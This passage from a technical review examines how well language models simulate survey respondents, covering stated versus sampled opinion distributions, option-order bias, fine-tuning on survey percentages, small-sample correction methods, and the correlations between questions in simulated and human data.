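| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Assigning the same probability to every option gives an error of 0.363. The probabilities that models assign to the answer letters, which OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA had relied on, did worse. The problem may be the letter probabilities themselves, because in a test with a biased coin they were far from the chance of heads even when the prompt gave it, while the percentages models stated and the strings of flips they wrote came close. Meister and colleagues cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273 by choosing a better temperature, but they had to use the human answers to choose it, and doing so barely helped Llama.

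Every model was more accurate when it estimated the percentage of a group choosing each answer than when it simulated a string of 30 answers from that group. The error was higher for the simulated answers by 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Opus. Some of this gap is sampling noise, since 30 random draws from the real human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

Few-shot steering beat persona steering for every model except GPT-3.5, and it also reduced stereotyping. Models given only the label "Democrat" overstated Democrats' interest in reading. On average, 25% of simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% of real Democrats, and 13% were "very unlikely", compared with 33%. However, few-shot steering needs existing survey data on similar questions from the same group.

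Crowd workers did the same task for the American items and the books, guessing how each group had answered. Their error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.259 for GPT-3.5's. Meister and colleagues find this unimpressive because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party, and nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about one another.

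The ranking of these models is out of date, but the gap between stating and simulating has persisted. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares stated and simulated distributions on nine tasks by Wasserstein distance, and most general-purpose models do better when stating. Models built to predict human behaviour tend to do better when simulating. Centaur-70B, for example, ranks second when simulating and last when stating. Group-level scoring by total variation has spread to many more domains, as in *SimBench* (2025).

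Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated percentages on 100 OpinionQA items had an error of 0.22 against Pew's results, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated people had an error of 0.46. To test whether badly chosen personas explained the gap, they copied the personas from the actual respondents to each item, but this did not reduce the error, which was 0.48. Simulation was also less accurate on the 25 items where GPT-4o's stated percentages were worst, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.34 for the stated percentages.

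### What closes the gap

A model that states accurate percentages for a population's survey answers may still give answers that don't match them when it is used as a respondent. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured how often this happens. It treats the stated percentages as the model's knowledge and the letter probabilities as its behaviour. The letter probabilities count as behaviour because, at the lowest temperature, the model outputs the option with the highest probability.

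One study compared three open-weight models with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions, naming the country in the prompt. On a score based on Wasserstein distance, where 1 is a perfect match, the percentages the models stated reached 0.84 to 0.88, and the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters reached 0.77 to 0.80. The top answers of the two distributions were about equally close to the most common human answer, so the stated percentages scored higher because of their spread. The two distributions had different top answers in 37% of questions, so a researcher could report a good score for a distribution whose top answer the model would not give.

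A prediction spread widely over the options can also score well without any knowledge of the country. When OLMo-3.1-32B stated percentages with no country named, Mongolia was the second-best match among 66 places, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion is spread fairly evenly over the options, so giving every option an equal share scores 0.863 against Mongolia, compared with 0.800 against the United States. OLMo scored 0.888 against Mongolia and 0.892 against the United States. Its gain over equal shares is a more believable comparison, at 0.025 for Mongolia and 0.092 for the United States.

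Liu and colleagues close the gap by mixing the two distributions:

D = w × D(letter probabilities) + (1 − w) × D(stated).

They choose the weight w to keep the mixture close to the stated percentages, with a penalty whenever another option ranks above the model's top answer. Suppose the stated percentages for three options are 45%, 35% and 20%, but the model's letter probabilities are 5%, 90% and 5%. With w = 0.2, the mixture is 37%, 46% and 17%, which keeps a realistic spread and puts the model's top answer first. Across six models and the three datasets from Meister and colleagues' benchmark, agreement with the model's top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%. Mongolia fell by an average of 11 places in the country ranking.

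The mixture describes a model more fairly, but its distance from human opinion was larger, 0.338 instead of 0.288, so a researcher who wants to estimate public opinion would do better with the stated percentages. The mixture also leaves the model unchanged, so simulated respondents keep giving the same narrow answers.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, change the model instead. For each prompt they draw 64 answers and reward each one according to how rare it is among the others:

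reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other 63 draws).

If the target is 70% yes and 90% of the other answers are yes, another yes gets a reward of −0.4 and a no gets +0.4. Giving all 64 answers in a group the same reward for their overall match would not work, because the training method compares answers within a group.

After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B drew much more accurately from opinion distributions given in the prompt. Arabi and colleagues measure error as excess total variation, which is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show after the same number of draws. Training removed 80% to 92% of this error on test prompts from GlobalOpinionQA and a task about drawing coloured balls, and 61% to 72% on the book ratings, which the model had not seen in training. When the prompt named the country or the contents of the urn but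 gave no percentages, the error fell by 56% to 69%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 points.

This training mostly teaches a model to draw from a distribution it is given. A researcher with no human percentages still depends on the model's own estimate, which may be poor in small models. On unfamiliar mathematical distributions, the untrained Qwen model's written-out probabilities were as inaccurate as its draws. Fine-tuning on survey percentages is meant to teach the model how people answer as well.

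### The order and labels of the options

A more basic objection is that the letter probabilities may depend little on the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The questions ask for facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and the prompts described no particular person. All the models favoured the option labelled A, small models most strongly.

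One example asks whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "yes" listed first, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "no" listed first, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling each pair to sum to 1, the model's share for "yes" is 88% in the first order and 16% in the second. Averaging the two cancels out the preference for A and gives 52% for "yes", although most people in the census data answer "no".

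After averaging over option orders, models that had only learned to predict text gave almost equal shares to every option on every question. The shares from instruction-trained models varied more but still did not come near the census. Even GPT-4, the closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will appear to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA data too. The lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic groups that seemed best represented in OpinionQA have the most even answers among the income, ideology and religious groups, while people over 65 and widowed people have the least even answers among the age and marital groups. This undermines the claim that the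 scores show whose views went into the training data. Mongolia's high rank shows that stated percentages can create the same false impression, even though they don't depend on the answer letters.

The objection is weaker against current simulations. Most of the 43 models are old, and they were asked about health insurance without any description of the respondent to base an answer on. Ahnert and colleagues also found that the probabilities models assign to answer letters are much more sensitive to the order and labels of the options than the choices large models generate are.

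Later work has turned the problem into a partial remedy. Jang and colleagues vary the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, choosing one of the 36 combinations at random for each simulated person and question. They call the method Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after the standard persona method of Argyle and colleagues. With the same number of calls, it cut GPT-4o's error on the 100 OpinionQA items from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spacing, punctuation and an opening phrase had almost no effect on the error.

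The original answers were so narrow that any extra variety might have improved the score, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the new answers were merely more evenly spread. On Qwen3-8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the model's own stated percentages fell from 0.51 to 0.29, and the pooled answers were then closer to those percentages than to equal shares. For GPT-4o, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans on each item correlated more strongly with the real gap (0.68, up from 0.57). The randomised prompts thus recovered some real opinion, though stated percentages were still much more accurate, at 0.22.

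### What a score for each question leaves out

All these benchmarks begin by turning human answers into a separate set of percentages for each question. Williams and colleagues do the same in the first step of their evaluation, where they add up the survey weights of the people who chose each option and divide by the total. The percentages don't record which answers came from the same person, so an error that affects only the joint distribution doesn't change the scores. Breaking results down by group helps only for the groups that are scored. Meister and colleagues score Democrats and women separately, so a model could do well on both and still be wrong about Democratic women.

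The methods that score best on these benchmarks can be poor for simulating a population. When a model states percentages for a group, there are no individual respondents, and drawing answers independently from those percentages leaves no correlation between items within the group. Prompt-Perturbed Argyle keeps one answer per person, but it independently picks a new order and phrasing for each question. This added variety acts like independent noise, which tends to weaken correlations. Jang and colleagues check only single items and the gap between the parties on each, so their checks don't test whether the simulated answers correlate with each other roughly as real ones do.

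## Training and correction experiments that target survey percentages

Without training for this task, a language model assigns each answer letter a probability that is a poor guide to public opinion. Researchers can train the model until these probabilities match real survey percentages, or they can leave it unchanged and use a small human sample to correct its results. Most of these experiments target the percentages for one question at a time.

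### The loss on option tokens

A training example consists of a group, a question and the percentage of the group that chose each option. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, describe the group with an answered question. For people in the southern United States, the prompt contains a question about region with "South" as the answer, then the survey question with lettered options, and ends where the next answer letter should come.

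The model gives each letter a score z, and the scores convert into shares that sum to 1:

p_θ(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training reduces the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the human shares p_H and the model's shares, averaged over all pairs of groups and questions:

loss = Σ p_H(k) × ln(p_H(k) / p_θ(k)).

The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Here it is for one question with three options.

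| | Support | Unsure | Oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Model's share | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Contribution to the loss | −0.235 | 0.208 | 0.277 | 0.250 |

The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the model's share minus the human share: +0.30, −0.15 and −0.15. Training therefore lowers the score for "support" and raises the other two. Subtracting these slopes from the scores would give shares of 72%, 21% and 7% and cut the loss to 0.13.

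The forward divergence puts the human distribution first in the formula, so the loss grows quickly when the model assigns too little probability to an answer that people do give. If the model gave "oppose" 0.1% and "unsure" 19.9%, the forward loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.95. The reverse divergence, which puts the model's distribution first, would rise only from 0.20 to 0.29. The forward version suits chat models because they tend to put nearly all their probability on one option.

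Updating every number in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so Suh and colleagues use low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B × A, to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

Suh and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B matched human survey answers more closely when trained on the full percentages for each group than when trained only on each group's most common answer. Before training, the model's average Wasserstein distance from human answers was 0.173. Training on the most common answer reduced it only to 0.163, while training on the full percentages reduced it to 0.106.

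### SubPOP

Suh and colleagues' dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer distribution. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel, a regular survey of US adults, with answers from 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, politics or religion. The other 133 questions, used only for testing, come from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. OpinionQA provides a second test, because SubPOP's training data exclude the survey waves that OpinionQA draws on.

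The table compares the best prompting method for each model with the fine-tuned version, using average Wasserstein distance.

| | OpinionQA, prompted | OpinionQA, trained | GSS, prompted | GSS, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

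Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance by 32 to 46% on OpinionQA and 39 to 42% on the GSS, relative to the best baselines. Reductions calculated from the averages in the table are somewhat smaller, at 32 to 40% on OpinionQA and 34 to 42% on the GSS. Giving every option an equal share would result in a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the GSS, and the smaller models were hardly better than that before training. Resampling human respondents gives distances of 0.031 and 0.033 from sampling noise alone, and even the best trained model is still about three times that far from the survey results.

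The improvement also extended to groups missing from the training data. Llama 2 7B closed an average of 47% of the gap between prompting and resampled humans for the 22 training groups, and 43% for 23 other groups. Those 23 included all four age groups, although no training example mentioned age. The gain was smallest for people of "other" race, at 28%.

A model could improve for every group just by learning how Americans in general answer. To check this, Suh and colleagues named one education group in the prompt and compared the model's answers with those of another group. Among real people, two groups' answers differ more when their education levels are further apart. The trained model reproduced this pattern after training on only two of the six education groups, while the untrained model did not.

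Transfer to new topics was uneven. Llama 2 7B's distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a survey wave about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on a wave about guns, which was not the topic of any training wave. A quarter of the training set gave 72 to 78% of the total improvement, and adding more data helped slowly. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

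### Country percentages

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same loss on World Values Survey results, with a country in place of a demographic group. They trained seven models on questions from 46 countries and tested them on new questions, on African and medium-income countries, and on new questions about those countries. Their measure is based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a randomly chosen one. The scores for the chat version of Llama 3 8B show how much of the gain depends on the country.

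| | Untrained | Trained | Trained, country replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

New questions are harder than new countries. In the control, most of the gain remains when the prompt names the wrong country, so the model mainly learned what survey answers usually look like. Part of this learning undoes the narrowing that chat training causes. Across all five tests, survey training raised the score of the base version of the same model from 0.765 to 0.812, and that of the chat version from 0.613 to 0.823.

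The model's predictions also depended on the order of the answer options. Shuffling the options lowered the score for African countries on the training questions from 0.881 to 0.820, a slightly larger drop than replacing the country caused. On a separate Pew survey, training raised the same model's score from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries. Cao and colleagues still advise against using such models to simulate surveys, partly because the predictions, with or without training, differed less between countries than real answers do.

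Training a model towards a country's overall answers can also shrink the differences it shows between groups within that country. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) trained six open-weight models towards Germany and Mexico with CultureLLM, an older method that uses paraphrased survey questions and target answers derived from each country's overall results. They compared groups defined by traits such as sex, age and education on four new questions. Training towards Mexico brought the models' average answers closer to Mexico's, but the score for how much groups within Mexico differed fell from 0.62 to 0.42, where 1 means as much variation as in the survey. Training hardly changed how well the models matched which groups gave similar answers, which was already their weakest point.

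CultureLLM doesn't train on full answer distributions, so this result isn't direct evidence against the KL loss. Da Silva and colleagues tested Cao's and Suh's methods on only one small model. Cao's method preserved differences between groups better than CultureLLM did, but the model trained with Suh's method still assigned many of the differences to the wrong groups.

### How answers shift with background

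In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) compare each trained model with its own training sample, because anyone who has those survey answers could report them directly. They took samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people from five large surveys and treated the full surveys as the truth. The samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the truth. After training on option tokens, Qwen3 4B was only a little closer than the samples, at 0.121, and Llama 3 8B was slightly farther away, at 0.139.

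The problem is that small groups have noisy percentages, which a model trained to match them will reproduce. Distribution shift alignment adds a second stage of training to reduce this noise. Suppose a sample includes 300 urban women in their thirties but only 12 rural ones. The method works in four steps:

1. Take the first-stage predictions for all pairs of groups that differ only in being urban or rural.
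2. Estimate how moving from urban to rural shifts the answers, comparing the two distributions at matching percentiles.
3. Apply the pooled shift to the prediction for the 300 urban women, which gives a target for the 12 rural women.
4. Train the model towards this target, changing only the prediction for the smaller group.

This lowered the distance to 0.106 for Qwen3 4B and 0.113 for Llama 3 8B. With Qwen3 4B, the result was closer to the truth than the sample was for 94 to 99% of groups, depending on the survey, compared with 48 to 63% after ordinary option-token training. Huang and colleagues estimate that their method needs 53 to 69% less human data for the same accuracy. The advantage is marginal in large samples, where the percentages contain little noise to remove.

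The theory behind the method assumes that background traits are independent, and pooling works best when a trait shifts everyone's answers the same way. If education moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, a pooled education effect will be wrong for both. The main comparison also lacks an ordinary regression on the background traits, which would pool information across groups without a language model. We therefore can't tell how much of the saving comes from the language model's information about people and how much comes from pooling.

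### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

A researcher can also leave a biased simulator unchanged and correct its estimates by measuring its bias. Suppose a simulator predicts that 70% of 8,000 described people support a policy. The researcher asks 100 real people, and 55% support it. The simulator predicted 68% for those same 100 people, which is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 13 = 57%. Statisticians call this rectification, or prediction-powered inference.

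Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a version with an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = λ × (mean of the N simulated answers) + mean of (y − λŷ) over the n human respondents,

where y is a person's real answer and ŷ the simulated answer for the same person. With λ = 1 this is the calculation above. With λ = 0 the simulator drops out and the estimate is the human average, 55%. With λ = 0.3 the estimate is 55.6%.

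The correction removes the bias on average whatever the value of λ, provided the human sample is representative. The simulator's contribution is to make the estimate more precise. The variance is

λ² × Var(ŷ) / N + Var(y − λŷ) / n,

and the second term shrinks only if the simulated answers help predict which people will give high or low answers. If r is the correlation between real and simulated answers and N is very large, the best λ reduces the variance to 1 − r² times that of the human sample alone. A correlation of 0.35 makes 100 human answers worth about 114, and a correlation of 0.1 makes them worth 101.

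Krsteski and colleagues estimated daily calorie intake and the average answers to two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They used four language models and corrected each estimate with 100 human answers. The table gives the error across the three tasks as a percentage of the true average.

| How the model was steered | Simulation alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
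| Fine-tuned on the survey's earlier waves | 34.7% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% |
| Prompted with demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompted with personas based on past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |

The reported bias of 24 to 86% for simulation alone includes a baseline with no language model, which reused the previous day's diet and picked survey options at random. That baseline had a bias of 24%, and the language models ranged from 35 to 86%. Most of SubPOP's error came from the calorie task, which is far from its training data. Its errors on the two Pew questions were also large, at 45% and 33%.

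The low errors after correction are due more to the 100 people's answers than to the models. The best λ, the weight given to the simulator, averaged about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the estimates relied mostly on human answers. The largest gain in precision came from personas on the calorie task, which made estimates from 100 people as precise as estimates from 114 people without a simulator. Many gains were only 1 or 2%. Giving the simulator full weight made the estimates less precise than using the 100 human answers alone.

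Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between training and correction on the calorie task. The two steps need separate people, because a model's errors on its own training data would understate its errors on everyone else. The bias was lowest with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. Increasing the number used for training from 200 or fewer to 600 or more raised the average bias from 1.2% to 3.0%, and the gain in precision only from 0.3% to 1.2%.

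A correction for the whole population can make the estimate for a subgroup less accurate. On the calorie task, the correction reduced the error in six of the seven groups tested but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The correction also leaves each person's simulated answer unchanged, and those answers were off by 815 to 1,418 calories on average, when the average person ate 1,766.

### Learning a correction for a frozen model

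Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, train a separate predictor that corrects a language model's answers without changing the model. The predictor takes several simulated answers and a numerical summary of the question's text. When it predicts an individual's answer, it also takes a summary of that person's profile. It learns to predict human answers by minimising squared error.

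Earlier corrections of this kind used only one simulated answer. Jiang and Liu use all the simulated answers because their spread can be informative. For example, 50 simulated people who all choose the middle option suggest something different from 50 who split between the extremes, even if the averages are equal. They prove that the best possible predictor using the full list does at least as well as the best one using a summary such as the mean. The proof doesn't cover predictors learned from limited data, so experiments are needed to test whether the full list helps in practice.

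The method was tested on two opinion surveys and on pupils' answers to mathematics questions. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

| | Uncorrected model | Predictor without simulated answers | Predictor with their mean | Predictor with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question averages, Twin-2K-500 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 6.7 |
| Question averages, OpinionQA | 15.5 | 11.7 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
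| Question averages, mathematics | 20.6 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Individual answers, Twin-2K-500 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Individual answers, OpinionQA | 22.3 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 15.7 |
| Individual answers, mathematics | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The simulated answers clearly help predict the average answer to a new question. For individuals, most of the improvement comes from training on human data, since a predictor that uses no simulated answers achieves at least two thirds of it. The individual test is also easier than a new survey would be, because it randomly splits person-question pairs, which lets the predictor learn from other people's answers to the same question.

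Such predictions are unsuitable as rows of a simulated survey. Minimising squared error produces the average answer for people with the same inputs, which removes the variation among them. In the two-party example, a predictor given only a person's party will predict 0.8 for both policies or 0.2 for both, so its predictions for the two policies have a correlation of 1, while the true correlation was 0.36.

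### Why the loss ignores who gave which answers

Training on separate items can still improve the joint distribution, because correcting exaggerated gaps between groups removes the excess correlation those gaps cause. The model can learn how opinion varies with age, education or residence without linked answers. Huang and colleagues (2026) changed such details in a profile and measured the error in the resulting shifts. Training on single answers cut this error from 0.262 to 0.169, and training on linked answers cut it to 0.164.

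Each SubPOP training example describes a group by a single trait, so a model trained on them learns only some of these differences. Suh and colleagues leave combinations of traits as an open question.

The loss contains no information about links between answers within a group. For two items and a group g, it is

KL(p_H(y₁ | g) ‖ p_θ(y₁ | g)) + KL(p_H(y₂ | g) ‖ p_θ(y₂ | g)).

This formula uses only the two sets of percentages. Suppose 40% of a group say yes to both items, 40% say no to both, and 10% give each of the mixed combinations. In another group, 25% give each of the four combinations. Both groups split evenly on each item, so they produce the same training targets, loss and trained model. A model that answers each item independently, with a 50% chance of yes, has zero loss for both groups. Over the full table of combinations, however, its KL divergence from the first group is 0.19,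 not far below the 0.25 in the three-option example above.

Replacing the percentages with individual answers wouldn't help by itself. If each training example contains one answer and a group label, the best-fitting model still gives the group's percentages, because nothing in the data connects two answers from the same person. Models trained on a group's writing, such as OpinionGPT, which was trained on Reddit posts, have the same limit if researchers ask each question separately. Even exact percentages for each party are not enough. The sampler that Bang and colleagues built from them scored 0 on their measure of reliability, where real respondents score 1.

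A model can learn how two answers are related only if one of them helps to predict the other in training. Some of Huang, Li and Shao's prompts include the person's trust in political parties and position on the left–right scale as background, so the model can learn, for example, how satisfaction with the government varies with trust in parties. It still learns nothing about how satisfaction with the government is related to the answer to another target question among people with the same background answers.

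Rectification could correct the estimated relationship between two items, because it works on regression coefficients as well as averages, but it similarly requires that the same people in the human sample answered both items. Even then, the simulated questionnaires would still contain the wrong combinations of answers.

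## Comparisons of correlations between questions

Scores for separate questions don't measure how the answers to different questions are related, so a smaller group of studies compares the correlations between questions in human and simulated data. Their conclusions depend heavily on whether they correlate individual answers or group averages.

### An early warning from election surveys

In 2023, a team of political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo stand in for 7,530 participants in the ANES surveys of 2016 and 2020. Each prompt gave a real participant's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. ChatGPT rated sixteen social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The team repeated this 30 times for each participant and collected 3.6 million ratings.

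Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups ranked in largely the same order. One standard deviation is a loose margin, because people's ratings of these groups vary widely. The simulated ratings varied much less, especially for racial and religious groups, which makes effects look easier to detect than they are. The team calculated how many partisans a survey would need for a 99% chance of detecting a change since 2012 in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. They got 33 using the simulated ratings and nearly ten times as many using the human ratings.

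The team found a larger problem when it ran regressions, which estimate how much a rating changes with one trait when the other traits stay the same. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. For about one coefficient in seven, a researcher using the simulated data would have concluded that a trait makes people warmer towards a group when it makes them cooler, or the reverse. Coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Those for party were too large, and those for the other traits were much worse.

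These regressions relate background traits to answers. They don't test whether two answers are correlated among people with the same background, or how well the whole pattern of correlations matches.

### From group averages to a correlation matrix

Williams and colleagues compared the whole pattern for two steering methods, persona prompting and OpinionGPT. Both use Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. OpinionGPT needs no persona in the prompt because it has a separate adapter for each group, trained on a Reddit forum such as r/AskAGerman.

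The human data came from the World Values Survey. Williams and colleagues chose 193 questions and ten groups that matched OpinionGPT's adapters: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. For each group and question they drew 500 answers, every one in a fresh prompt. They then compared the simulated and human data in three steps:

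1. Calculate each group's average answer to each question, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a table with ten rows and one column per question. Eighteen questions have unordered options and therefore no average, which leaves 175 columns.
2. Correlate every pair of columns across the ten groups. If the groups that value family most also value authority most, those two questions have a high correlation. There are 15,225 pairs.
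3. List the human correlations and the simulated ones in the same order, and compare the lists.

The comparison uses two scores. With u for a list of n correlations, Williams and colleagues define them as

ρ = corr(u_human, u_simulated),

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (u_human − u_simulated)²).

The first, Pearson agreement, is high when the same pairs of questions have relatively strong or weak correlations in both lists. The second, root mean square error, measures how much the correlations differ in size. An example with three pairs of questions shows why both are useful.

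| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pearson agreement | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human correlations | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | | |
| Simulator A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Simulator B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.33 |

Simulator A exaggerates every correlation but has the pattern exactly right. Simulator B has it backwards, yet its error is hardly larger.

### The better method depends on the score

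OpinionGPT's marginal answer distributions were closer to the human ones than the unsteered model's for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompting's for eight. Persona prompting improved on the unsteered model for every group except liberals. It also narrowed the range of answers, often to a single stereotyped option, whereas OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than those of real people.

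The correlations gave a different ranking. The table also shows the floor for these measures, which is the score for shuffled human averages, and the ceiling, which is the score for two halves of the human sample.

| | Agreement, questions | RMSE, questions | Agreement, topics | RMSE, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
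| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompting reproduced the pattern of human correlations better than OpinionGPT did, although an agreement of 0.158 means its correlations account for only 2.5% of the variation in the human ones. OpinionGPT better matched the size of the human correlations. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into twelve broad topics, persona prompting improved slightly and scored better than OpinionGPT on both measures, while OpinionGPT's agreement with the human pattern disappeared.

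A simulator whose correlations are all zero would have an error of about 0.78, so the steered models, at 0.638 and 0.679, improve on it only modestly. That error equals the typical size of the human correlations, which can be estimated from the error of 0.849 after shuffling. Shuffling ten values produces chance correlations whose squares average 1/9, so the human correlations must have a typical size of about √(0.849² − 1/9) = 0.78.

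Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate adapters may have diverged from one another, whereas persona prompting uses one unchanged model for every group. Each adapter could represent its own group well even if the differences between groups, which produce the correlations, were inaccurate. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the measure may also contribute to the result. It uses only group averages, so it doesn't penalise persona prompting for giving nearly everyone in a group the same answer.

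### Ecological correlations

The study's main limitation is that its correlations are between group averages. Statisticians call these ecological correlations, which can differ greatly from the correlations between individuals' answers. In the two-party example, the correlation between individuals' answers is 0.36, but the correlation between the party averages is 1, because two points always lie on a straight line.

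Even the sign can differ. Suppose two groups of equal size answer two yes/no questions as follows.

| | Yes to both | Only the first | Only the second | No to both | Average yes, each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 24% | 36% | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| Group B | 4% | 36% | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| Everyone | 14% | 36% | 36% | 14% | 50% |

The group that says yes more often to the first question also says yes more often to the second, so the ecological correlation, which is computed from group averages, is 1. But most people say yes to exactly one of the two questions, and the correlation across individuals is −0.44.

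Averaging each group's answers removes the variation within groups, which in most surveys is much larger than the variation between them. This is why the human correlations in the study are so large, about 0.78 on average. The psychologists Ana Ma and Derek Powell surveyed people in the US on 64 varied attitudes, and the strongest of the 2,016 correlations between individuals' answers was only 0.76.

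The ten groups also overlap. For example, a German woman of 50 with left-wing views belongs to four of them. Men, women and the two age groups each include people from every country surveyed, so their averages are probably similar, and the correlations will mostly reflect differences between the four regions and between left and right. A different set of groups could produce different correlations. The study's narrow confidence intervals (0.15 to 0.17 for persona prompting's agreement) don't cover this uncertainty, because they come from resampling the model's 500 answers while keeping the groups and questions fixed.

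The scores also cannot detect whether answers within a group are related to each other, as Kumagae and Kaneko's proof about shuffled answers implies. In this study, the model's answers within a group were unrelated because it gave each one without seeing the others. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the loss of information and propose having a model complete whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones, then correlating the answers across simulated respondents. Their results also come from one small model and from Reddit users, who are younger than the public and mostly write in English, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold for other models or populations.

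### Treating each conversation as a respondent

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared how answers to different questions correlate in language models and in people. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered a set of 143 World Values Survey questions in each conversation, and each conversation counted as one respondent. Libovický then measured the distance between the correlation matrices for the models and for real participants.

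The prompts did not describe a person, so the description did not vary between simulated respondents in a given setting. The second term in the law of total covariance is therefore zero, and all the correlation comes from how a model's later answers depend on its earlier ones. The table compares the models' answers with those of US participants. "Reasoning first" means that the model justified each answer before giving it.

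| Model and way of answering | Error in average answers | Strength of correlations | Distance from human correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B, number only | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, number only | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| EuroLLM 9B, reasoning first | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
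| EuroLLM 9B, number only | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning first | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, number only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| US participants | | about 1.66 | |

The setting with the most accurate averages, Mistral with reasoning, produced correlations far stronger than the human ones. The error in its averages was 0.022, about the difference between two Western countries. The distance between its correlations and the human ones was 1.62, well above the 0.95 between the United States and Iran, the largest distance between any two countries in the comparison. Across all models, languages and countries, settings with better averages tended to have slightly worse correlations (the two error measures had a correlation of −0.39).

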